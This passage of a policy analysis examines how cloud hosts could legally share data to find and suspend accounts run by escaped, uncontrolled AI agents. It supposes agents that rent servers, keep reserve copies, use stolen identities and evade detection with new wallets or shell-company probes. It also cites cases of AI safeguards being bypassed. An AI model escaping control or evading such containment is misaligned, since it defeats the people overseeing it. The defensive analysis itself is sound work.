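No court has ruled on a joint suspension by hosts. The boycott cases suggest this order, from the lowest risk to the highest:

| Design | Why A suspends an account | Main antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | A valid order requires it | The order turns out to be only a request |
| Shared facts only | A's staff judge the evidence | The hosts also exchange plans or sensitive business data |
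| Recommended action | A's staff accept the scheme's advice | Members follow the advice so regularly that it works as an agreement |
| Automatic rule | A has promised to suspend every listed account | The promise is itself an agreement to refuse service |

A binding order carries the least risk because each host obeys the government instead of an agreement with its rivals. An official's informal request would give much weaker protection. The consumers suing the AI developers stress that no agency compelled the companies to act.

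Even if the hosts share only facts, they still need a common time for suspension. Each host could decide whether to suspend an account and record its reasons before learning what the others had decided. The scheme's operator could then propose a time, which any host could decline. A plaintiff could still challenge the agreement on timing, but the hosts could use their records to show that they had not agreed on whom to refuse.

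A recommendation from the scheme's operator would save small hosts work. But E, which has little evidence of its own, might follow every recommendation without checking. Members would need to be free to disagree and keep a customer without penalty. If C could expel E for ignoring a recommendation, the recommendation would be close to an order.

The automatic rule is the fastest design and the riskiest, because under *Silver*, a promise to obey future instructions counts as collective action. The rule would remove E's 30 hours of checking, but also the independent judgement that best protects the hosts in court. A host could instead program its own systems to suspend accounts that match several strong indicators, and remain free to change the settings. This would keep much of the speed, but if all five hosts adopted identical settings after a meeting, a court might infer that they had agreed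 on them.

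## Data protection law and customer identifiers

Data protection law protects living people, so an AI agent has no rights under it, but the accounts it opens may contain real people's details. If 15 of the 60 rogue accounts at host A use stolen names, a warning that lists all 60 wrongly implicates 15 victims of identity theft. A warning may also list a legitimate customer by mistake, such as the animation studio. The law doesn't protect the studio directly because it is a company, but it does cover the owner's name, email address and card details.

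The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European statute, applies whenever a company collects, stores or sends personal data. The United States has no general equivalent, but the Stored Communications Act limits what hosts may disclose.

### Whether an identifier is personal data

Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, counts email and IP addresses as identifiers in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company can identify somebody without a name if it can tell that person from others and treat them differently, and a wallet address or login key allows that. Ordinary details can also identify someone in combination. In the guidelines' example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both.

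If an agent invented its name and earned the money in its wallet, those details don't relate to any real person and fall outside the GDPR. But A usually can't tell which accounts have a real person behind them. The EDPB advises companies to treat a mixed set of records as personal data unless they handle the parts separately, so A should assume that the GDPR covers all 60 accounts.

Hosts could try to take shared data outside the law by replacing identifiers with codes, a step called pseudonymisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such codes in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some to the accounting firm Deloitte under codes. The CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal*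 (2025) explains that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient that can't identify the people it relates to. The case concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies its reasoning to the GDPR.

The ruling is of little help to hosts, because a code is useful to C only if C can match it to a customer. The EDPB considers data personal for both sender and recipient if the recipient may be able to identify the person. National Law Review published an objection that this reads the ruling too broadly. The dispute matters most to a sender that can't identify anyone itself, but A knows its own customers. A promise by C not to identify them wouldn't settle the matter either, because the EDPB doesn't treat a ban in a contract as equal to a ban in law.

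### A legal basis for the warning

To send a warning, A needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. Customers can withdraw their consent, and no general law obliges A to warn other hosts, so the most likely ground is legitimate interests. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* sets out the test for this ground. A bears the burden of proving that its interest is lawful, real and precisely stated, that it needs to use the data to serve that interest, and that the person's rights do not override that interest.

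The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, help A with the first step. Recital 47 recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest and recital 49 recognises network security, but both cover only strictly necessary uses of data. A could rely on them for accounts that used stolen cards or attacked other computers, but it would have more trouble with an account that pays its bills and has attacked nobody. Since nobody has documented a rogue AI population, a regulator might consider A's interest in stopping one speculative unless A had specific evidence, such as a developer's report of stolen weights.

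In *M.I.C.M.* (2021), the CJEU accepted in principle that an internet provider could tell a copyright owner which customers were behind IP addresses used for file sharing, if the request was justified, proportionate and not abusive. Private companies can therefore exchange names over suspected wrongdoing in some cases. But if a login key is enough for C to find the linked accounts, A doesn't need to send names. The balance also depends on how C responds to a warning, because having an analyst check an account intrudes much less than shutting it down automatically.

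### Suspected offences and fraud registers

Article 10 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. A company may use such data only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Countries differ on whether the rule covers suspicions. Dutch courts have applied it to well-founded suspicions, and a Dutch company may need a licence from the data protection authority to share them. It is therefore safer for A to report that one key controls 12 machines than that a customer committed card fraud.

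The Dutch data protection authority has licensed a register through which banks and insurers warn one another about fraud. A firm may list someone only if it has enough evidence of their involvement and the listing is proportionate. Another firm that searches the register learns only that there is a match, and its security staff then ask the firm that made the entry for details. An entry can last up to eight years. Hosts could copy the limited search, but eight years would be far too long to keep a cloud address listed.

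In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million over an internal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax administration had no legal basis for the list, kept entries too long and left many of them wrong or out of date. Hosts that ran a shared list with the same faults could face fines too.

### What the customer must be told

When A collects a customer's details, it must say who may receive them. In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU ruled that this duty depends on whom the sender can identify when it collects the data, so A can't avoid it by pseudonymising the data later. A general notice at sign-up that A shares signs of fraud and attacks with other hosts should cover ordinary warnings, so A would not have to write to the suspect when it warns C.

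A European host that receives a warning must separately inform the person the warning concerns, normally within a month. The host can wait if informing them would seriously impair the warning's purpose, as alerting a rogue agent would.

Customers can also ask for a copy of their data and the names of the recipients. An agent using a stolen identity could use such a request to find out what the hosts know. If A has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it may demand proof of identity. National laws may also allow A to withhold details that would damage an investigation, though they differ on when this is allowed.

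### Who is responsible

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. A is a controller when it sends a warning, and C is one when it searches its records. The operator of a shared list is a processor, which acts on others' instructions, if it only stores what the hosts send. It becomes a controller if it decides whom to list. Hosts that design a scheme together may be joint controllers, and a wronged customer could then claim full compensation from any host responsible for the harm.

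The customer is usually the controller of files on a rented machine, and the host is the processor. A therefore can't treat the studio's client files as its own records and send them to C. A is responsible for account details such as payment and login records.

### SCHUFA and decisions by machine

Article 22 generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no such decisions because it calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and lenders decided whether to lend. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a rough account of the method but withheld the weight of each factor.

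In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score nearly always led to a refusal. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have got an explanation, because SCHUFA would have denied deciding anything and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

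If the operator of the hosts' list gives each account a risk score and the reseller E suspends every account above 90, the score would probably count as the decision, even if someone at E had to click to confirm each suspension. The operator would then need one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring and service security as purposes for which a law might authorise automated decisions, but the recital itself doesn't authorise them.

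Hosts can reduce this risk by having a person examine the evidence, with enough time and authority to disagree. If the reviewer approves all 500 suspensions after ten seconds each, the host would struggle to present them as human decisions. It also helps to share facts, such as that one wallet paid for 12 accounts, instead of predictive scores such as "92% likely to be rogue", which are close to what SCHUFA produced.

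### The EU's digital omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data. A draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change and the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi.

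The Council of the EU announced its common position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a new Article 25a would state when pseudonymised data are personal, in line with *EDPS v SRB*. Critics quoted in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* fear that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the law. Even if they are right, hosts might gain little. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), included a paragraph specifically on passing coded data to a company that can identify the person, as A would be doing.

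Another proposed article would make it easier to claim a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop or run AI. It might help hosts train a shared detector by federated learning, but it is less relevant to sending C a wallet address. The Council would also relax the duty to inform people in low-risk cases, but reporting someone as a suspected rogue AI is unlikely to count as low-risk. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had not adopted its position by late October, and it must still negotiate with the Council.

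### Why hashing an email address hides little

A could hash its suspects' email addresses and send C only the hashes. Although a hash can't be reversed, anyone who has it can guess an address, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match.

Combining 10,000 first names, 100,000 surnames, 10 ways of joining them and 10 popular email services gives 100 billion likely email addresses. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second can hash them all in 100 seconds, and every match reveals an address. Hashing all 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet address format, takes about four seconds. Someone trying to recover a hashed Bitcoin wallet address can hash every address on the public ledger.

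The hosts could mix a shared secret into each hash, which would stop outsiders from testing guesses about the original identifier. Any member would still know the secret and could test its own guesses. Nobody can guess a random login key, but email addresses are easier to guess because people rarely choose them at random.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a method by which two hosts compare lists and learn only which entries they share. Suppose A has a list of suspects' wallets and C has a list of its customers' wallets. In a common version, both hosts turn each wallet into a number by the same public method, and each chooses a secret exponent. The exchange then works as follows:

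1. A raises its suspects' numbers to its secret exponent and sends C the results.
2. C raises those results to its own exponent.
3. C raises its customers' numbers to its exponent and sends A the results.
4. A raises those to its exponent and returns them in the same order.
5. C compares the two lists. A wallet on both lists produces the same final number, because the order of the exponents makes no difference.

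The hosts divide each result by a large prime number and keep only the remainder, which makes it infeasible to work backwards. As a small example, suppose the prime is 23, A's exponent is 3, C's exponent is 5, and a suspect's wallet is represented by the number 4. A sends the remainder of 4³, which is 18, and C computes the remainder of 18⁵, which is 3. If C has a customer with the same wallet, C sends the remainder of 4⁵, which is 12, and A returns the remainder of 12³, which is also 3. A customer whose wallet is represented by 9 ends up with 6, so C sees no match.

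C learns which of its customers match, and A learns only how many entries C submitted. Checking C's suspects against A's 600,000 accounts would take each host about a minute on a processor that does 10,000 of the required steps a second. At 32 bytes an entry, A's list would take about 19 megabytes in each direction.

The method has larger drawbacks. It finds only exact matches, so an agent can evade it by using a new wallet. It also doesn't show why a wallet is on the list, so C would have to ask A. A dishonest member can submit guesses. For example, a shell company run by rogue agents could enter the agents' wallets as "customers" and find out which ones the hosts had discovered. Limits on the length and number of lists would slow this down but not prevent it. The GDPR still applies, because C learns something about an identifiable customer from a match. However, A can argue more strongly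 that it shared no more than necessary.

### The Stored Communications Act

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts companies that offer communication, storage or computing services to the public. It distinguishes the contents of communications from records about customers. Contents include messages and probably most files a customer uploads to a rented machine. Records include names, payment details and login times.

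| | To another company | To the US government, without a legal order |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Only under an exception, such as the customer's consent | Only under an exception, such as an emergency |
| Records | Allowed | Only under an exception, such as an emergency |

C may therefore give its competitor A the wallets and email addresses behind its 40 accounts, but it normally can't volunteer the same list to the FBI. The FBI can get basic subscriber and payment details with a subpoena, other records with a court order, and contents with a warrant. If an American agency joined the hosts' exchange, every warning would become a disclosure to the government. This supports Kelly and Saade's choice to keep agencies outside their consortium. Even where the Act permits C to share records, C is still bound by its own contracts and privacy policy.

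The start-up script is a harder case because the agent uploaded it. C might argue that a hash reveals nothing of the script's meaning, but the law on this is unsettled. C could also write consent to such sharing into its terms of service. It's unclear whether an AI agent can give legal consent by accepting them, although the agent couldn't sue over the disclosure. Another exception lets C disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, but this doesn't clearly extend to protecting A's. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, as long as it remains in force, overrides these limits for valid threat indicators once C has removed unrelated personal information.

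C may give the government both contents and records if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the disclosure can't wait. Card fraud would not qualify. An attack on a hospital's computers probably would, but the mere presence of an AI that nobody controls probably would not. Impostors can also abuse this emergency exception. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police making emergency requests, and a rogue agent could try the same trick to learn about an investigation.

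### Host A warns host C

Suppose A is in Ireland and C is in Texas. A has found that 12 of its accounts share a login key and a start-up script. Some paid from the same wallet, and three used stolen cards.

Because the data would leave the EU, A needs a lawful way to transfer them as well as a legal basis for sharing them. A can rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework if C has joined it, which means promising to follow certain privacy rules. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. If C hasn't joined, A and C can sign the European Commission's standard contract clauses in advance. As a last resort, the GDPR allows occasional transfers that serve a compelling interest, but A would have to inform both its regulator and the person concerned, which could alert the agents.

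With those arrangements in place, the rules suggest the following choices:

| What A holds | Should A send it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Login key | Yes | It is strong evidence and contains little about a person |
| Hash of the script | Yes, if A can lawfully obtain it | A may hold the script only as the customer's processor |
| Wallet address | Yes, with dates and the number of accounts | C needs the context to recognise a shared exchange wallet |
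| IP addresses | Yes, with times and an early expiry date | They may soon belong to someone else |
| Email addresses | Preferably through private set intersection | They may belong to victims |
| Stolen card details | Not as a sign of a suspect | They identify the victim |
| Names and identity documents | Not in a first warning | C can search without them |
| Files and messages | No | They are the customer's data, and may concern other people |

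A should write down its reasons and its assessment of the risks before the first warning, when it is not under time pressure. C then searches its records and has an analyst examine each match. C may send A the records of the accounts it finds because A is a private company, but it needs an exception to include the accounts' contents.

If A later clears one of the 12 accounts and corrects or erases the data, the GDPR requires it to tell every recipient unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A therefore has to record what it sent and to whom. C should keep the same kind of record if it passes the warning on.

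## Why small hosts join or stay out

A host that joins a sharing scheme pays to vet its customers and loses the income from those it suspends, while other hosts and the victims of fraud get most of the benefit. Host E might therefore stay out even if the law allows it to join. This matters because, in the model of provider hopping, the rogue AI population kept growing once about a third of its attempts to open accounts went to hosts outside the scheme.

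### What joining would cost host E

Suppose E has 1,000 accounts and earns $5 a month on each after paying for the machines it resells, for a total of $60,000 a year. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| If E joins | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Staff time to review warnings | −$15,000 |
| Legal advice and insurance | −$4,000 |
| New customers who give up during a stricter sign-up | −$1,800 |
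| Lost income from the 20 rogue accounts | −$1,200 |
| Fewer customers lost because networks block E's addresses | +$5,000 |
| Better reputation | +$3,000 |
| Less fraud and unpaid use | +$1,000 |
| Result for E | −$13,000 |

If removing the population's reserve copies saved other hosts and fraud victims $50,000, the net gain would be $37,000, but E would still lose $13,000, more than a fifth of its earnings.

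A small host that takes cryptocurrency gains little from reducing fraud. When a customer pays with a stolen card, the bank can take the money back after the customer has used the machine, and the host still has to pay for that machine. Cryptocurrency payments don't carry this risk. Salad, which rents out GPUs, tells customers that such payments are final once they settle. A host that collects them in advance keeps the money whoever the customer is, so it has less reason to check.

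### What hosts ask for at sign-up in 2026

Cloud hosts vary widely in what they require from new customers. DigitalOcean uses payment information to verify identity (*Payment Methods*, 2026). Latitude.sh is stricter, and new customers can use only some functions until they add a card and pass a further check, for example through Stripe Identity (*Verifying your account*). Database Mart may review an account by hand and ask for more proof of identity, partly because its payment providers require it (*Account Verification*). Another server company puts every new customer through several checks (*Customer Verification & KYC Policy*).

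Runpod, which rents out GPUs, accepts cards, cryptocurrency and, for transactions above $5,000, business invoices. A customer needs only one hour's credit to start a machine. Customers who pay in cryptocurrency must complete any identity checks that the payment company requires, so Runpod's screening of them depends partly on how strict that company is.

Checks also turn away honest customers. Runpod warns that fraud filters sometimes block card payments, usually for up to 24 hours, and recommends setting up cryptocurrency as a backup. A customer who needs a GPU the same day may go to a competitor.

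These are the hosts' own descriptions of their rules, so they can't show how carefully staff apply the rules or how many rogue agents would get through.

### Four kinds of hold-out

Hosts stay out for different reasons, and a remedy that works on one may be useless or harmful with another.

| Kind of hold-out | Why it stays out | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Can't afford an abuse desk | Reviewing warnings costs more than it saves | Free tools and shared staff |
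| Doesn't look | Ignoring complaints costs it almost nothing | A penalty for ignoring them |
| Sells tolerance of abuse | Abusive customers are its business | Prosecution and higher running costs |
| Is outside the reach of the relevant law | No court or regulator involved can compel it | An invitation if it is honest, or pressure through its suppliers if it isn't |

Fining a host that can't afford an abuse desk might put it out of business without improving anyone's vetting. A host that doesn't look for abuse wouldn't use free tools. Admitting a host that sells tolerance of abuse would be worse than leaving it out, because it could pass every warning on to the customers concerned. Foreign hosts aren't necessarily dishonest, and Kelly and Saade would welcome reputable ones into their consortium once it was running.

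Resellers may look negligent only because they can't see inside their customers' machines, so a scheme should judge them by whether they answer the questions they can answer from their records.

### Which complaints a negligent host acts on

In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) examined the internal records of an unnamed host with a bad reputation. Dutch investigators had copied the records in a 2020 raid. Over nine years, the host received about 1.3 million abuse reports and notified the customer in 2.6% of cases. Most reports were about copyright. Excluding those, the host notified the customer in 9.7% of cases.

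The host responded mainly to senders who could hurt its business. It notified customers about 84% of Spamhaus's reports of botnet controllers and 60% of its reports of spam, since Spamhaus could block email from the host's whole network. Reports from Level 3, a network operator that exchanged traffic with the host, led to 93 notices, possibly because the host feared losing the connection. Automated complaints from strangers' servers rarely had any effect. As pressure from the Dutch government grew, the host notified customers about a larger share of reports of child sexual abuse material, reaching 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020.

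Factors other than power also mattered. Of the phishing reports from Netcraft, a takedown service, 72% led to notices. Bijmans and colleagues attribute this partly to Netcraft's thorough checking and detailed evidence. C could match the quality of those reports, even though it couldn't threaten anyone as Spamhaus can.

An abuse notice is also a much milder step than a suspension. The researchers found that the host had ended service for only four customers over abuse, all for attacks that flooded victims with traffic and could damage the host's own network. One reseller kept its account despite more than 18,000 reports of malware, phishing and password guessing.

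This host shows that the four kinds can overlap. Fewer than five people dealt with its customers, it ignored most complaints, and it had moved its registration to the Seychelles. But its data centre was in the Netherlands, so Dutch investigators could raid it. Bijmans and colleagues are reluctant to call it "bulletproof" because they saw minimal effort rather than an intention from the start to enable abuse. On that evidence, it was mostly a host that didn't look for abuse, and a penalty for ignoring complaints was the right remedy.

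Outsiders would have had trouble reaching that judgement. Earlier research treated short-lived announcements of address ranges as a sign of a malicious network, because a host may rotate its addresses to escape blocklists. At this host, 43% of the announcements lasted less than half a year, compared with between 47% and 81% at three reputable Dutch hosts.

Abuse counts are a misleading measure of a host's effort to prevent abuse. *Rotten apples or bad harvest?* (2018) analysed phishing sites at 45,358 hosts and found that structural factors, such as a host's size and type of business, could explain 84% of the variation in abuse counts. A host with many phishing sites may therefore just have many websites. The remaining 16% doesn't measure effort alone, since it also includes errors in the data. A scheme that ranked its members by the number of rogue accounts found would penalise large hosts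 for their size, and might penalise hosts that look carefully.

Offering help may be a better test of why a host ignores warnings. If the host accepts a free tool and starts answering warnings, it was probably short of money or staff. If it refuses both help and requests for information, pressure makes more sense.

### MaxiDed, a marketplace for abuse

*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) studied MaxiDed, a host that advertised servers along with the kinds of abuse it allowed on them. Dutch and Thai police seized its systems in May 2018, which gave the researchers records of seven years of orders and payments.

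MaxiDed had no internet addresses of its own. Outside merchants found servers at ordinary hosts and listed them on MaxiDed's website at a higher price. After a customer chose a server and paid in advance, the merchant rented it from the host, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the sale. If the host discovered the abuse and shut the server down, the customer bore the loss.

Customers paid only a modest premium for servers that allowed abuse. The median monthly price of a virtual server was $35, compared with $25 for one that didn't allow it. For physical servers, the prices were $146 and $95. Customers limited their risk by renting for short periods. Those with the riskiest activities typically paid for a month at a time, and if the server went down early, they lost a median of six days they had paid for.

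The servers that MaxiDed sold came from 394 ordinary hosts. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers, but Noroozian and colleagues doubt that pressuring those fifteen would have achieved much, since the merchants had hundreds of other hosts to use. Most of the hosts probably didn't know whom they were supplying. When the researchers checked a sample of servers, only 24% of the address records named a company that had taken over the addresses from the host, and none named MaxiDed.

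One merchant on the MaxiDed marketplace bought from 276 hosts. If those hosts had compared payment details, some might have noticed they shared a customer. A sharing scheme could therefore reach rogue AIs that rent through a marketplace like MaxiDed, even though the marketplace itself would never join. The merchant could avoid this by using a new account and wallet at each host, which would take some time and money.

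MaxiDed's finances were its weak point. Over the seven years, it took in $3.4 million and made about $280,000 before paying staff. It lost money in 2017 and 2018. A 9% rise in its recorded costs would have eliminated the profit unless it raised its prices. But its owners used the same servers for DepFile, a file-sharing site that hosted child sexual abuse material. DepFile made about $4.4 million and left MaxiDed with nearly $400,000 in unpaid bills, so the owners had a reason to keep MaxiDed running at a loss. The records cover a single company that closed in 2018, and GPU rental may have different margins.

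### Making it cheaper to join

Staff time is E's largest cost of joining, and small hosts could share it. If several of them employed one analyst and E's staff cost fell from $15,000 to $3,000, E's yearly loss from joining would shrink to $1,000. If standard contracts also cut E's legal costs from $4,000 to $1,000, E would gain $2,000 a year.

Larger hosts have a reason to pay for this help. If A received $20,000 of the $50,000 that E's participation saves others, A could cover E's original loss of $13,000 and still gain $7,000. Kelly and Saade want the consortium to guide smaller hosts to low-cost or open-source detection tools. Free software alone would help E less than a shared analyst, because E would still need someone to review the matches.

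Lighter rules for members could also help. If identity checks cost E $10,000 a year and joining exempted it from them, its loss from joining would fall to $3,000. The exemption alone would therefore not make joining worthwhile for E, but adding the shared analyst would. The US Department of Commerce's proposed exemption would work similarly.

### Making it costlier to stay out

The Dutch host's records are good evidence that a threat to cut off service gets attention. For a reseller such as E, the threat has to come from the host whose machines it resells. If E believes that staying out carries a one-in-four chance each year that A will end their contract, its expected loss is at least $15,000, more than the $13,000 joining would cost. But if E can easily move to another supplier, as MaxiDed's merchants could, the threat loses most of its effect.

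Payment companies can apply pressure too. MaxiDed found PayPal much harder to use during 2015 and had abandoned it by early 2018. Meanwhile, it took more and more payments in Bitcoin, and around the end of 2017 it added eight other cryptocurrencies. This pressure would work better on a host whose honest customers want to pay by card.

The neoclouds C and D depend on the few companies that make advanced GPUs, and often on a handful of large customers. Either group could insist that C and D join. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* warns that newer AI clouds may lack mature security operations, and that a shortage of computing power may lead organisations to put quick access ahead of security. Customers therefore have little power to set conditions when GPUs are scarce. Chip suppliers have more, because a neocloud that refuses their terms may get no chips, but they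 also want to sell as many chips as they can. Neither group could do much to make E join if it resells only ordinary servers.

Governments can impose sanctions that forbid companies under their jurisdiction to deal with a named host. Sanctions can affect a host abroad through its banks and suppliers. But the Dutch host used three brand names in nine years, so a list of names would soon have been out of date. In MaxiDed's case, merchants rented the servers from ordinary hosts, which might not have realised they were supplying a sanctioned company. Sanctions are also far too severe for a host whose only fault is being unable to afford an analyst.

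Since February 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act has required hosts to have a procedure for handling notices of illegal content and to give priority to notices from officially appointed "trusted flaggers". *Evaluation of Anti-Abuse Strategies Among Hosting Providers* found no statistically significant fall in malicious IP addresses after the act took effect, and names limited resources and uneven enforcement among the likely reasons. This is a reason to doubt that a legal duty can replace an abuse desk, though it doesn't prove that the act had no effect. If the operator of the hosts' scheme became a trusted flagger, E would have to give its notices priority. But the notices would have to concern illegal content, and a paid-up account that stores a public model may contain none.

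### The small hosts' objection

Small hosts can object that these schemes are designed around the systems and budgets of the largest companies. Kelly and Saade propose legal agreements, an incorporated body, a common data format and a shared technology platform. They expect members' methods to become more alike over time, and a small host may reasonably suspect that it will have to make most of the changes. Fixed costs would also take up a larger share of a small host's budget than of a large cloud provider's.

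The objection that joining costs small hosts too much is strongest against a scheme that requires every member to connect its own detection software. Most of Lantern's participants used a web interface instead in 2025, which suggests that this requirement isn't necessary. Fees in proportion to revenue would lower part of the cost for small hosts.

The number of warnings would still be a problem, because it depends on how much the large members find. If A and B sent out 1,000 warnings a week and E's analyst had ten hours to review them, each would get 36 seconds. E would need a simple program to check each warning against its payment records and discard those that matched no customer. If one warning in 500 matched, the analyst would have two to investigate and five hours for each.

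## Who may order a coordinated suspension

If host E refuses to join any sharing scheme, someone with legal power over it might still force it to suspend its 20 accounts. Suspending accounts at several hosts can involve four acts that people often confuse. C *requests* a suspension when it asks A to act, and A may refuse. An industry body *recommends* one when it reviews the evidence and advises its members to suspend the linked accounts. A court or agency *orders* one, and a host that disobeys faces a penalty. The host normally *executes* the suspension itself, unless police seize the hardware.

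### Six possible authorities

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Authority | Legal power | Speed | Reach | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each host | Its terms of service | Minutes, once staff decide | Its own accounts | Customers, through its contracts |
| Industry body | Only what members have agreed to | Hours | Its members | Its members |
| Developer of the escaped model | Control of its own service | Minutes there, days elsewhere | Agents that call its service | Its customers and the courts |
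| Court | Binding orders | Days | Hosts in its jurisdiction | Higher courts |
| National agency | Whatever a statute gives it | Hours | Hosts under that statute | Courts and the legislature |
| International channel | None | Hours to weeks | Countries that cooperate | The governments involved |

A host that wants to suspend an abusive account doesn't need an order, because its terms of service already allow it. An industry body could declare an incident, as GIFCT does after terrorist attacks, and let each member decide whether to suspend accounts.

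The developer probably knows the model best and can cut off agents that depend on its service. Axios describes an existing product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. But the developer has no such control over stolen weights running at C. A 2016 US trade secrets law lets courts order surprise seizures. The applicant must show that the person holding the secret obtained it wrongfully, but C did nothing wrong and the agent isn't a person.

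An international channel can carry only requests to suspend accounts, not orders. Under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, member countries keep contact points open around the clock, mainly to preserve evidence and help investigators. Compelling a host abroad to suspend an account would still require an order from that host's own authorities.

### Court-ordered seizures

Courts have already ordered simultaneous action at several hosts. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a federal order against Rustock, a botnet that sent spam from about a million infected computers. US marshals escorted Microsoft's staff as they seized the botnet's control servers from five hosting companies in seven American cities. The court had kept the case secret until the seizure, so the botnet's operators had no warning.

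Microsoft has repeatedly asked courts for temporary restraining orders, which a judge may issue without hearing the other side. The applicant must swear to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard, and must explain why it gave no notice. It must normally deposit security to cover the losses of anyone the order wrongly restrains. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. Hosts and domain registries are not usually defendants in these cases, so Microsoft has also relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts require others to help carry out their orders.

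Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 is the closest precedent for AI. In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unknown people for using stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service. They had built software that evaded the service's safeguards and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

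The case shows that a company can get an order before it knows whom it is suing, but it still has to allege that some person or company broke the law. If the hosts told a judge that nobody controlled the agents, they would have no defendant. They could rarely be sure that nobody did, so they could honestly sue unknown persons. Police have less difficulty, because a search warrant describes the place to search and the things to seize, and doesn't have to name an owner.

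A judge who hears only one side also has to rely on that side's estimate of the harm to others. In June 2014 a court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, whose customers included criminals. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious addresses, but a technical error also cut off legitimate users, about 1.8 million customers by No-IP's count. Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled.

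### Emergency, sanctions and communications law in the US

No US statute plainly lets an agency order hosts to suspend an AI agent that has no owner. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue emergency directives, but only to civilian federal agencies.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, the government can block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. This would fit a population of rogue AI agents that foreign criminals had started and still profited from, but it fits badly if the agents hold their own wallets and nobody else has a claim to the money.

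The Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that obscures the source of cryptocurrency payments, raised a similar problem. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the parts of the program nobody could change were not property, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury later lifted the sanctions. A rented server is different because it belongs to the host, but the government would still have to find a foreign person with an interest in the rental.

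Executive Order 13984, the source of the proposed identity checks, is closer to what the five hosts need. It also directs the Department of Commerce to provide for measures requiring hosts to restrict or refuse accounts held by particular foreign persons or from particular countries. But the rule is still unfinished, and these measures, too, apply only if the customer is foreign.

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The president's power over radio stations is wider and also applies in other national emergencies. No court has decided whether a data centre counts as a wire facility. Even if it does, the section was written for closing stations, and closing one of A's data centres to remove 60 accounts would cut off thousands of other customers.

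### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government has used export control law to restrict access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Department of Commerce requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

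Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but had never issued one this broad.

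The department cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from all countries. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

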